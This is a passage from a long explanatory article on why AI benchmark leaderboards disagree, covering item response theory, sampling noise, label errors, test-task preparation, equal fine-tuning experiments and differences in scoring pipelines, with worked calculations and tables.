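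A few mislabeled items rarely matter when the gap between models is large, but they can on a saturated benchmark. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's labels are wrong. On a 1,000-item benchmark with that error rate, about 935 items would be correctly labeled. If the stronger model solves 926 of those and the weaker one solves 924, the weaker model will still score higher if it matches the wrong key on at least three more of the other 65 items than the stronger model does.

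The no-reversal result is also limited to percentage scores and does not cover estimated abilities. The two-parameter model weights each right answer by the item's discrimination. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that two language models with equal accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. Switching a leaderboard from percentages to ability estimates may change its order without any new test.

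### How often chance reverses two models

Epoch AI's data includes WeirdML, in which models write machine learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, in which they solve visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. As a result, a model needs about 35 more points of ability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

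Take a weaker model with an ability of 145 and a stronger one with an ability of 150. For the chance calculation, imagine that each benchmark has 100 independent questions, all with the same chance of success for a given model. (The real benchmarks have other numbers of tasks.) On WeirdML the expected scores are

weaker model: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × (145 − 145.4))) = 49.2%

stronger model: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × (150 − 145.4))) = 59.1%

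so the expected gap is 9.9 questions. The number of right answers out of 100 has a variance of 100P(1 − P), which is 25.0 for the weaker model and 24.2 for the stronger one. The variances add up, and the standard deviation of the gap is √49.2, or 7.0 questions. The expected gap is therefore 9.9/7.0 = 1.41 standard deviations above zero. A normal distribution falls more than 1.41 standard deviations below its mean about 8% of the time, and that is how often the weaker model would come out ahead.

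The table repeats the calculation for ARC-AGI and for an invented easy benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and a slope of 0.1. The last column shows how many questions would bring the chance of a reversal down to 5%.

| Benchmark | Expected scores | Expected gap | Standard deviation of gap | Weaker model ahead | Questions for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 49.2% and 59.1% | 9.9 | 7.0 | 8% | about 140 |
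| ARC-AGI | 47.9% and 72.4% | 24.5 | 6.7 | 0.02% | about 20 |
| Easy benchmark | 97.1% and 98.2% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 30% | about 970 |

These percentages count a tie as half a reversal. The weaker model scores higher outright about 7%, 0.01% and 22% of the time. For ARC-AGI, with ties counted as half, the normal distribution gives 0.01% and the exact binomial probabilities give 0.02%.

Of the three benchmarks, the easy one has the least random variation in its scores, with a standard deviation of 2.1 questions. It is still the worst at ranking the two models, because the gap between their scores shrinks even more than the noise does. Its slope is slightly steeper than WeirdML's, so the poor result comes from its low difficulty.

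The 8% figure for WeirdML depends on the assumption that all questions are equally difficult. If a shallow slope comes from sharp items with widely spread difficulties, chance affects the ranking much less. On the spread-out benchmark described earlier, models with abilities of 0 and 1 also have expected scores of 50% and 60%. But each model is almost certain to pass or fail most of the items, so its score varies little between runs. With 100 items, the weaker model would score higher less than 0.1% of the time. A shallow slope alone therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark ranks models poorly.

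Real scores can also scatter more than the calculation assumes. Epoch AI estimates the scatter separately for each benchmark, starting from a prior with a typical standard deviation of around 10 percentage points for a model with an expected score of 50%. Chance alone would give 5 points on a test of a hundred independent questions. Doubling the noise in the table would raise the chance of a reversal to 24% on WeirdML, 3% on ARC-AGI and 40% on the easy benchmark. Epoch AI's scatter includes the effects of special skills, preparation and test conditions as well as chance, so part of it would recur in the same direction if the test were repeated.

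For a single score S on N questions, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, give the usual 95% margin:

1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N)

In tests of small models, the average margin was 8.3 points on COPA, which has 100 questions, and 0.7 points on MMLU, which has 14,042.

### What "Lost in Benchmarks?" found

To find out why leaderboards disagree, Zhou, Huang and colleagues analysed 11 well-known benchmarks item by item in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (AAAI 2026). They ran 12 language models on all 41,871 items. Eight were strong models of the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were much weaker, such as Gemma-2B. They included the weaker models because many items would otherwise have had only right answers.

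The PSN-IRT method uses two small neural networks. One receives a label for the language model and estimates the model's ability. The other receives a label for the item and estimates its difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and "feasibility", the highest chance of success even for a very able model. A formula like the one for multiple-choice items then combines these five numbers into the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to match the recorded answers. The method correctly predicted 80% of the answers held back from training, compared with 71 to 72% for conventional ways of fitting the same formula.

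The benchmarks were too easy for the strongest models. Few items had a difficulty above 1, while DeepSeek-V3 and other top models had abilities well above 3. On average, one more unit of ability would have raised a top model's expected score by about 0.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond.

No benchmark was best on every measure, and the benchmarks with the most discriminating items tended to have the least information per item. Across the 11 benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.82. Five of them show the pattern:

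| Benchmark | Items | Average discrimination | Average information per item | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.58 | 0.0004 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.53 | 0.0004 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.20 | 0.0008 | 11.2 |
| TheoremQA | 800 | 1.07 | 0.0013 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.86 | 0.0014 | 0.3 |

MATH and GSM8K separate weak models from strong ones sharply, but their items are so easy for the strong models that they give hardly any information about how those models differ. The total in the last column is the number of items times the average information per item. MMLU has the highest total of the five, about 40 times that of GPQA Diamond, because it has so many items. That total is valid only if MMLU's items are independent, which is doubtful.

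Zhou and colleagues also treat some estimates as signs of poor items. They suspect that models had seen a question about the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield in training, because its guessing floor was 0.75, far above the 0.25 expected from blind guessing. But an item that even weak models get right may just be easy. They attribute the low average feasibility of GPQA Diamond (0.64) and TheoremQA (0.50) largely to vague or flawed questions. Such questions cannot be the main reason for GPQA Diamond's low value, since later models have scored above 80% on it. Much of the apparent ceiling came from the limits of the 12 models.

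Their last experiment compared ways of choosing a smaller set of items, using as a reference a ranking based on human votes from Chatbot Arena and a similar Chinese site. The ranking from all 41,871 items had a Kendall's tau of 0.64 with this reference with weak models included and 0.24 without them. These values fit comparisons of ten and seven models with eight pairs in opposite order each time, which would mean that the two rankings disagreed only about the order of the strong models.

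Choosing the 1,000 items with the most information raised the tau among the strong models from 0.24 to 0.90, leaving only one of 21 pairs in opposite order. A random 1,000 items left it at 0.24, and the 1,000 most discriminating items raised it only to 0.38. On the most discriminating items, the scores had a standard deviation of 42 points with the weak models included and less than one point without them, so nearly all the strong models must have scored about the same.

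The experiment is good evidence that discrimination is the wrong criterion for ranking strong models, but weaker evidence that 1,000 well-chosen items rank models better than the full set. Only seven strong models were tested, the item estimates came from the same models' answers, and the benchmark rankings were compared with a ranking by human votes, not by correctness. The gain was also small when the weak models were included, with tau rising from 0.64 to 0.69.

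### Many items and few models

Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers. They checked the estimates by refitting the model on random subsets of the items, and the resulting discrimination estimates correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 with those from the full set. But every refit used the same 12 models, so the check does not show whether 12 other models would have given similar estimates.

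Tests for people usually have thousands of test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions the standard methods were designed for. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in the item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Testing the same model again makes its own result less noisy but does not add a test-taker.

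Discrimination, *a*, is the hardest parameter to estimate with few models. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimate of *a* grows without limit. With few models, such a split can easily occur by chance. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured the effect with up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They divided the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and re-estimated the discrimination of those items in the other. The items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

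The usual remedy is a prior, a starting assumption that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values unless the data strongly support them. With priors, the items kept 68% and 76%, a large improvement, but the most discriminating items in a list will still tend to look better than they are.

Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most of their benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts per item, and gave all items the same discrimination. Their difficulty estimates changed little when they left out one model at a time. Paquin and Jain had MMLU results from 1,000 models, and difficulties estimated separately from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99. But many of these models were near-copies, and they came from only 50 combinations of base family and size. The correlation shows that the estimates are stable for models of this kind,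 but not that the same questions would be hard for newer models.

Estimates of an item's difficulty and discrimination depend partly on which models were tested, even when there are thousands of them. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,544 models, mostly from an archived leaderboard. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. The mathematics questions were also among the hardest for these models. Their low discrimination could mean that the questions are poor, or that few of the models were good enough at mathematics for the differences between them to show.

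### Are the questions independent?

The noise calculation treats each question as separate evidence, but questions can have more in common than the ability they are meant to test. A model that misreads one table may misread the next, and a model trained on many law texts may do well on all the law questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* points out that a language model's answers can be related even though it has no memory of earlier questions, because two questions may depend on the same additional factor.

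If m questions in a group have a correlation of r with each other beyond what ability explains, n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. A hundred questions in groups of ten with an r of 0.1 are worth about 53. On the WeirdML example, this would raise the chance of a reversal from 8% to 15%.

Paquin and Jain consider the problem severe for MMLU. Its questions were written in blocks by subject, and questions in the same block share a topic, source and format. They therefore put the effective sample size closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions.

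*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found little correlation between items after accounting for ability. Only about 1% of item pairs on ARC and HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests, had a correlation above 0.20, a common warning threshold. On GSM8K, 0.2% of pairs did. The average correlation was close to zero on every benchmark, for example 0.004 on HellaSwag.

Strong correlations between individual questions therefore seem rare, but very weak correlations among all questions could still matter on a long test. If the average correlation of 0.004 were real and not an estimation error, 1,000 questions would give only as much information as about 200 independent ones. The margins of error that assume independence are best read as lower limits, especially for benchmarks with thousands of questions from a few sources.

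### Does choosing better items reduce the noise?

The most sceptical evidence comes from Madaan and colleagues, who in 2024 studied 13 benchmarks and over 280 models, including versions saved during training. For their item analysis, they measured an item's discrimination as the correlation between 70 models' results on that item and their overall scores. They then compared the values for the 14 best models with those for the rest. On GSM8K, the two sets of values correlated at −0.30, so items that separated the weaker models well tended to separate the best models slightly less well. Between random groups of models, the correlation was 0.58.

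The information formula in item response theory would predict this finding, because an item that separates weak models is often one that all strong models get right. The finding shows that a set of items chosen using today's models can fail to separate stronger models released later.

Madaan and colleagues removed the least discriminating items, up to a fifth of a benchmark, but this brought only modest improvements and shifted the average scores. They also tested 100-item sets that other researchers had selected with item response theory. They trained ten copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point. The standard deviation of the copies' scores rose from 0.8 points on the full ARC-Challenge to 1.8 on the 100 items, and from 0.2 to 2.1 on HellaSwag. When 70 models were ranked, the small sets ordered up to 12% of pairs differently from the full benchmarks, with more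 changes among the better models.

Much of that extra noise probably comes from using fewer items. Going from HellaSwag's 10,042 items to 100 would increase purely random noise about tenfold, which is roughly the observed rise. This is a good reason not to use 100 items to compare similar models, but it does not show that the selection was useless, because the selected items were compared with the full benchmark rather than with 100 random items.

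Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have since compared selected items with random sets of equal size. They chose items using three quarters of their models and tested them on the remaining quarter, in 20 random splits. The selected items estimated the full scores with less error than the random ones. The held-out models were a random quarter, not the strongest, so the doubt about future models remains.

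It is also possible to reduce the noise without changing the items. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that averaging a model's results across several versions saved during training consistently made comparisons more reliable. This mainly helps developers, since outsiders rarely have access to those versions.

Difficulty has proved a safer guide than discrimination for choosing items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected items using results in one language and checked how well they preserved the results in another. On held-out MMLU data, the Spearman correlation was 0.88 when the item response model estimated only difficulty, 0.78 when it also estimated discrimination, and 0.73 when it included a guessing floor as well.

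## What makes one model truly better on one benchmark and worse on another?

When two models swap places by more than chance can explain, they may have different skills, their developers may have prepared them differently for the tests, or the testers may have run them under different conditions. Difficulty and discrimination cannot fully explain such a swap, and adding questions to either benchmark will not make the rankings agree.

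### Two abilities instead of one

Suppose that coding and vision are separate abilities. Model A has a coding ability of 2 and a vision ability of 0, and model B has 0.5 and 1. If a benchmark gives coding a weight of w, the ability that counts on it is

w × coding + (1 − w) × vision

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly coding (w = 0.8) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 |
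| Mostly vision (w = 0.2) | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9 |

A leads on the coding benchmark and B on the vision benchmark. A leads on any benchmark that gives coding more than 40% of the weight (w > 0.4), and B leads below that. A coding benchmark full of screenshots might give coding less than 40%, which is one way two benchmarks with the same label can rank the models differently.

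Adding more questions only makes the reversal clearer. If every question on the vision benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, the expected scores are 35% for A and 48% for B. With 100 independent questions, A would still score higher by chance about 4% of the time. With 400, that probability falls to about 0.02%.

### Claude, Gemini and "Claudiness"

Ho and colleagues estimated a single ability for each of 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks, then checked where the actual scores departed from those the abilities predicted. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance in scores on average.

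SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, was an exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better there than its ability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. Their caution is justified because many scores came from outside sources that did not test all models with the same software.

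Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave all the listed benchmarks similar positive weights, so it looks like general ability.

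The second component had high positive weights on benchmarks that test agents on multi-step tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights on the video benchmark VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why it was named "Claudiness".

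On its own, this result could be due to chance, because the component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar entries.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, each based on at least two benchmarks. Most generations of Claude, including recent ones, did better at software engineering than their general index would suggest. Because the pattern recurs across generations, it is less likely to be a fluke. The shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

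None of these analyses shows why Claude leads in coding. Claude may be better at programming, or its training may have resembled the coding benchmarks more closely than other models' training did.

### Which models succeed on which items?

Two models can also differ within one benchmark. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, extend item response theory by giving every language model and every item a position on a map:

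ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability + easiness of the item − distance between model and item

P is again the probability of a correct answer. Two models with the same ability can now succeed on different items because they are close to different parts of the test.

Luo and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. Within many tasks, items that landed close together had the same correct answer. One task, Web of Lies, has 122 items with the answer "Yes" and 128 with "No". A model called BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Each model probably gave the same answer every time, so their scores of 49% and 51% only reflect how many items had that answer. On a version with 60% "Yes" items, BgGPT would win by 60% to 40% without being any better at reasoning.

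A tendency to do better on items with particular correct answers can affect a whole ranking. A small model based on Microsoft's Phi-3 answered 3,253 items correctly and a much larger DeepSeek model answered 3,239, but only one of the two was right on 2,158 items. Luo and colleagues estimated how much this tendency contributed to each model's score. When they removed that contribution, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

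Adjusting a ranking for models' letter preferences does not necessarily improve it. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models twice, once by the letter each model chose (A, B, C and so on) and once by the full text of its answer. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. Adjusting the first ranking for letter preferences lowered the correlation to 0.88, although one might have expected it to rise. They conclude that a ranking needs a stated target, such as performance under the conditions in which people will use the model.

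In a group of 100 models, the map improved predictions of hidden results even after the researchers had accounted for each model's habits on each task and answer. So the models also had different strengths, which a total score mixes with their habits.

### Training on the test task

Developers can raise a benchmark score without teaching a model anything new about the subject. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions end up in the training data. For example, a developer might add many question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this cheating. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico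 City, which the organizers allowed all athletes to do.

Researchers tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and compared those from before November 2023 with later ones. For the same amount of training compute, the later models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models (trained them a little further) on the same data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the later models had no significant lead on either benchmark.

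Models also moved in the rankings, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. The largest moves were 21 places on GSM8K and 16 on MMLU.

Testers normally run ARC and HellaSwag without showing the model the answer options. They check which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. With this method, the later models had no significant lead over the earlier ones. When the researchers presented the same questions with options A to D, as in MMLU, a large lead appeared. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. Memorized answers should have helped in both formats, so the later models were probably just better at multiple choice.

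As a further check, they fine-tuned only the older models. The fine-tuned versions outperformed the originals by about as much as the later models had. Differences in preparation can therefore produce the whole gap, although the later models may also have had other advantages.

### What happens when every model gets the same preparation?

If benchmarks disagree because models are unequally prepared for them, preparing the models equally should make the benchmarks agree. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, ICLR 2026) tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks covering language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

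The researchers first tested every model as it was. Then, for each benchmark, they fine-tuned a copy of every model on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training questions. They tried three learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This gave 1,464 fine-tuned models, and they tested each one on the benchmark it was fine-tuned for.

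| Measure | Models as they were | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average tau of NQ-Open (factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Tau between the two math benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance captured by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Preparing the models equally reduced the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite order from 24% to 12%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, so a few unusual benchmarks cannot explain the result.

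Zhang and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning itself had created the agreement, for instance by favouring models that learn quickly from exercises. They ranked the models before any fine-tuning by how well they predicted ordinary text from Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific papers, using only text from 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. So the fine-tuning mostly revealed differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models the tau was only 0.51, so fine-tuning may have created more of the agreement among them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower value to instruction training, which tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

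Part of the improvement may come from fine-tuning lifting models above chance, rather than from correcting unequal preparation. In the earlier experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, one whole family of models scored no better than chance before fine-tuning. A benchmark cannot rank models that all score at chance, so lifting them above it would by itself increase agreement.

The models all had published weights and ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Tau tends to be high when models differ this much in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in a large set of leaderboard scores is mostly a stand-in for model size. The range of sizes cannot explain why tau rose, since the models were the same before and after, but tau may be lower than 0.76 among models of similar size.

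The choice of benchmarks may also have helped. Each had to have at least 1,000 training questions, which many newer benchmarks do not provide. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models.

Equal preparation measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, not its performance as released. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own task needs to know that potential, but someone who uses a chatbot as it comes does not benefit from it.

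### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and training a model on substitutes can distort the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on different sets of math exercises, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points (*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, 2026).

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, in two stages. The first stage teaches the format with a single question whose answer is known. In the second, the model answers the benchmark's questions many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the majority, so this stage doesn't require an answer key. The choice of the first question changed the score by less than one point. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on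 the other half, where the models scored almost as well. The method also made the rankings on two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar.

Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, those versions scored 27 points higher on average. After all the models had gone through the two stages, the gap nearly disappeared. They conclude that much of the reported progress was familiarity with the task. But by then the base model had received some training of the same kind as its rivals, so the result shows that a little training could add the missing performance, not that the base model could already perform that well without it.

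One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger model and stayed ahead after equal preparation. Their lead is therefore better evidence of a real difference in skill.

### Why developers prepare for the test

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a leaderboard as a game between developers. Each has a model of fixed quality and can raise its score with extra preparation, which costs money and brings smaller and smaller gains. The reward depends only on the rank, so overtaking the next model up is worthwhile if

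cost of overtaking < reward for the higher place − reward for the current place

If this is true anywhere in the ranking, the game has no stable outcome, because at least one developer always wants to change its level of effort. Otherwise, no developer puts any effort into extra preparation, and the ranking follows quality. The danger is greatest when scores are close together, as on a saturated benchmark or one that is still too hard for every model.

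If the tester first gives every model the same preparatory training, a model needs more extra training to overtake another, because all of them have already made the easy gains. Chen and colleagues estimated this effect with Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Without the preparatory training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 preparatory steps for every model, a change would have taken 384,668 more. That last figure comes from extending fitted curves to about three million training examples, so only its rough size is meaningful. The experiment also covered only one family of models and used their size as a proxy for quality.

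Competition can also make models more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a common leaderboard can lead developers to invest in the same capabilities. If so, benchmarks may agree partly because developers all work towards the same tests.

### The same questions under different conditions

Two models can change order when the tester changes the procedure, even if their skills and preparation stay the same. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and ran ten models on them. For each benchmark, they checked the questions, the prompt, the settings for generating answers, the program that extracts and scores the answers, and how the results are combined.

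Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, contain nearly identical tasks. In one, a model rates how severe a software vulnerability is, and in another, it names the group behind an attack. Tau between the two benchmarks was 0.29 for the first task and 0.24 for the second, which means the two benchmarks ranked roughly 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite order on each task.

Berriche and colleagues trace much of this to scoring. On the attack task, CTI-Bench has a lenient score that gives credit for related groups and for other names of the same group, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear, while AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. On the vulnerability task, AthenaBench leaves unreadable answers out of the average. Counting them as maximally wrong lowered the scores of nine models by up to 85 points.

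On another benchmark, RedSage-Bench, the scoring method alone reversed two models:

| How the tester obtains the answer | Gemma-4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes an answer and a program extracts it | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| The tester compares the probabilities the model gives each option | 86.6% | 59.2% |

RedSage-Bench has 30,000 questions, so chance cannot explain either gap. Berriche and colleagues do not consider either method better in general. The first method is closer to ordinary use, but its scores also depend on whether the program can read the model's answer.

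Other differences were plain errors. RedSage-Bench's official settings stop a model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so it was always cut off before answering, and correcting this raised its score by 85.9 points. SecEval limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service that runs GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because letters in the error messages happened to match some of the right answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

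Berriche and colleagues then reran all the benchmarks with procedures as uniform as the tasks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On a set of 100 computer security questions from MMLU, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47. All four models specialized for cybersecurity fell on this set, by three to seven places. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

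The new ranking also depends on choices, such as using a language model to read and judge the answers. The audit covers only cybersecurity, and other fields may have fewer errors. Still, the audit is strong evidence that a disagreement between benchmarks may not reflect any difference between the models.

### Scaffolds and reasoning budgets

Agents' test scores also depend on the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, manages its input and determines when it stops. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results for GPT-4o on coding tasks that range from 23.2% with one scaffold to 38.8% with another. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%, but part of that may be due to differences between the two models.

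Newer experiments find that the harness has a smaller effect on scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, so a harness can affect cost far more than rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks. The three models ranked in the same order whether they used a shared harness, their developers' own harnesses or an open-source one.

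The results are consistent with each other, though they cover only three models. A change of a few points can reorder models only if their scores are close. On Anthropic's page, GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 1.7 points on FrontierCode, well within the range that Vats and Golev observed.

The reasoning budget, which limits how much a model may write before it answers, raises a similar problem. Ho and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 tokens and several OpenAI models at their "high" setting. For its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI kept only each model's best score across settings. Both choices are reasonable, but if two benchmarks differ in this choice, their scores are not for quite the same models.

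### Specialization or artefact?

Some researchers see disagreement between benchmarks as useful information. If models have different strengths, a programmer should look at coding benchmarks and ignore the rest, and a single ranking would hide the differences that matter. Others think much of the disagreement is an artefact of how models are prepared and tested, and that testers should remove it.

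Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why choosing the benchmark closest to one's own task is not enough. Benchmarks meant to test the same skill give conflicting results, no benchmark matches a real task exactly, and companies often adapt models before using them. The first two reasons apply to any user. The third is weaker for the leading commercial models, which many people use without further training.

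Their experiment does not settle the matter either. Fine-tuning on medical questions may remove a model's unfair advantage from familiarity with the format, but it may also teach a weaker model some of the medicine that a stronger one already knew. Either effect could produce the same rise in tau.

Asking the same questions with a different procedure can separate the explanations. If the order of two models depends on whether the answer options have letters or on how a program reads the answers, the reversal is an artefact for anyone interested in the subject. The cybersecurity results mostly fail this test. Claude's lead in coding is better supported because it appears across several benchmarks and generations of models.

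A second test is to give every model the same few examples of the benchmark's format. A lead that then disappears probably came from familiarity with the format, while one that survives, as it did for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, is more likely to come from skill. The fewer examples it takes to remove a lead, the stronger the evidence that it came from familiarity, because a few examples are less likely to have taught the skill itself.

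The most direct evidence would come from new tasks that no developer could have prepared for. Epoch AI proposes a related test for the broader question of whether one underlying ability drives most benchmark scores or developers improve many separate abilities at once. Either explanation would produce the large first component in its data. If scores on an unusual, unpublished benchmark still followed general ability, that would favour a single ability. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual.

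The same approach would work for Claude's lead in coding. A tester could try Claude and its rivals on recent bugs from private software projects, with the same scaffold and reasoning budget. If Claude did better than its general ability predicts on several such sets, programmers could count on the advantage, whatever training produced it. If the advantage appeared only on well-known benchmarks, it would mostly reflect preparation for them. Giving each model the same fine-tuning would be a useful further check, but some commercial providers make this difficult, so outsiders have to rely on new tasks for many of the leading models.

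## What do older and newer models, tested together, reveal about a benchmark?

If the newest models all score between 88 and 98% on a benchmark, their scores reveal little except that it is too easy for them. Older models may score anywhere from 27 to 73% on the same benchmark, and their scores show which models it can separate and how steeply scores rise with model capability. Testing both generations on a second benchmark also shows how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

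### Six models and two benchmarks

Suppose three legacy models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and three current models have abilities of 2, 3 and 4. All six take two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1. The easy one has a difficulty of 0 and the hard one a difficulty of 3. The response curve gives these expected scores:

| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | −1 | 27% | 2% |
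| Legacy | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Legacy | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| Current | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| Current | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| Current | 4 | 98% | 73% |

On the easy benchmark, the gap between the weakest and strongest models is 46 points for legacy models but only 10 for current ones. On the hard benchmark, it is 10 points for legacy models and 46 for current ones.

The models' expected scores fall in the same order on both benchmarks, but chance is more likely to change the order of models whose scores are close. With 100 independent questions, and counting a tie as half a win, the model with an ability of 3 would beat the model with an ability of 4 about 12% of the time on the easy benchmark and 0.03% of the time on the hard one. The weaker of the two weakest legacy models would beat the other about 0.03% of the time on the easy benchmark and 12% of the time on the hard one.

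The hard benchmark is harder for all six models, but which benchmark is more informative depends on the model's ability. At an ability of 0, a question from the easy benchmark carries 5.5 times as much information as one from the hard benchmark, and at an ability of 3 the ratio is reversed. The two are equally informative at an ability of 1.5, halfway between their difficulties.

Testers would have good reason to drop the easy benchmark if they ran only current models, or the hard one if they ran only legacy models. In either case, they could not easily tell that scores on the two benchmarks rise equally steeply with model ability.

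### Too easy or too shallow?

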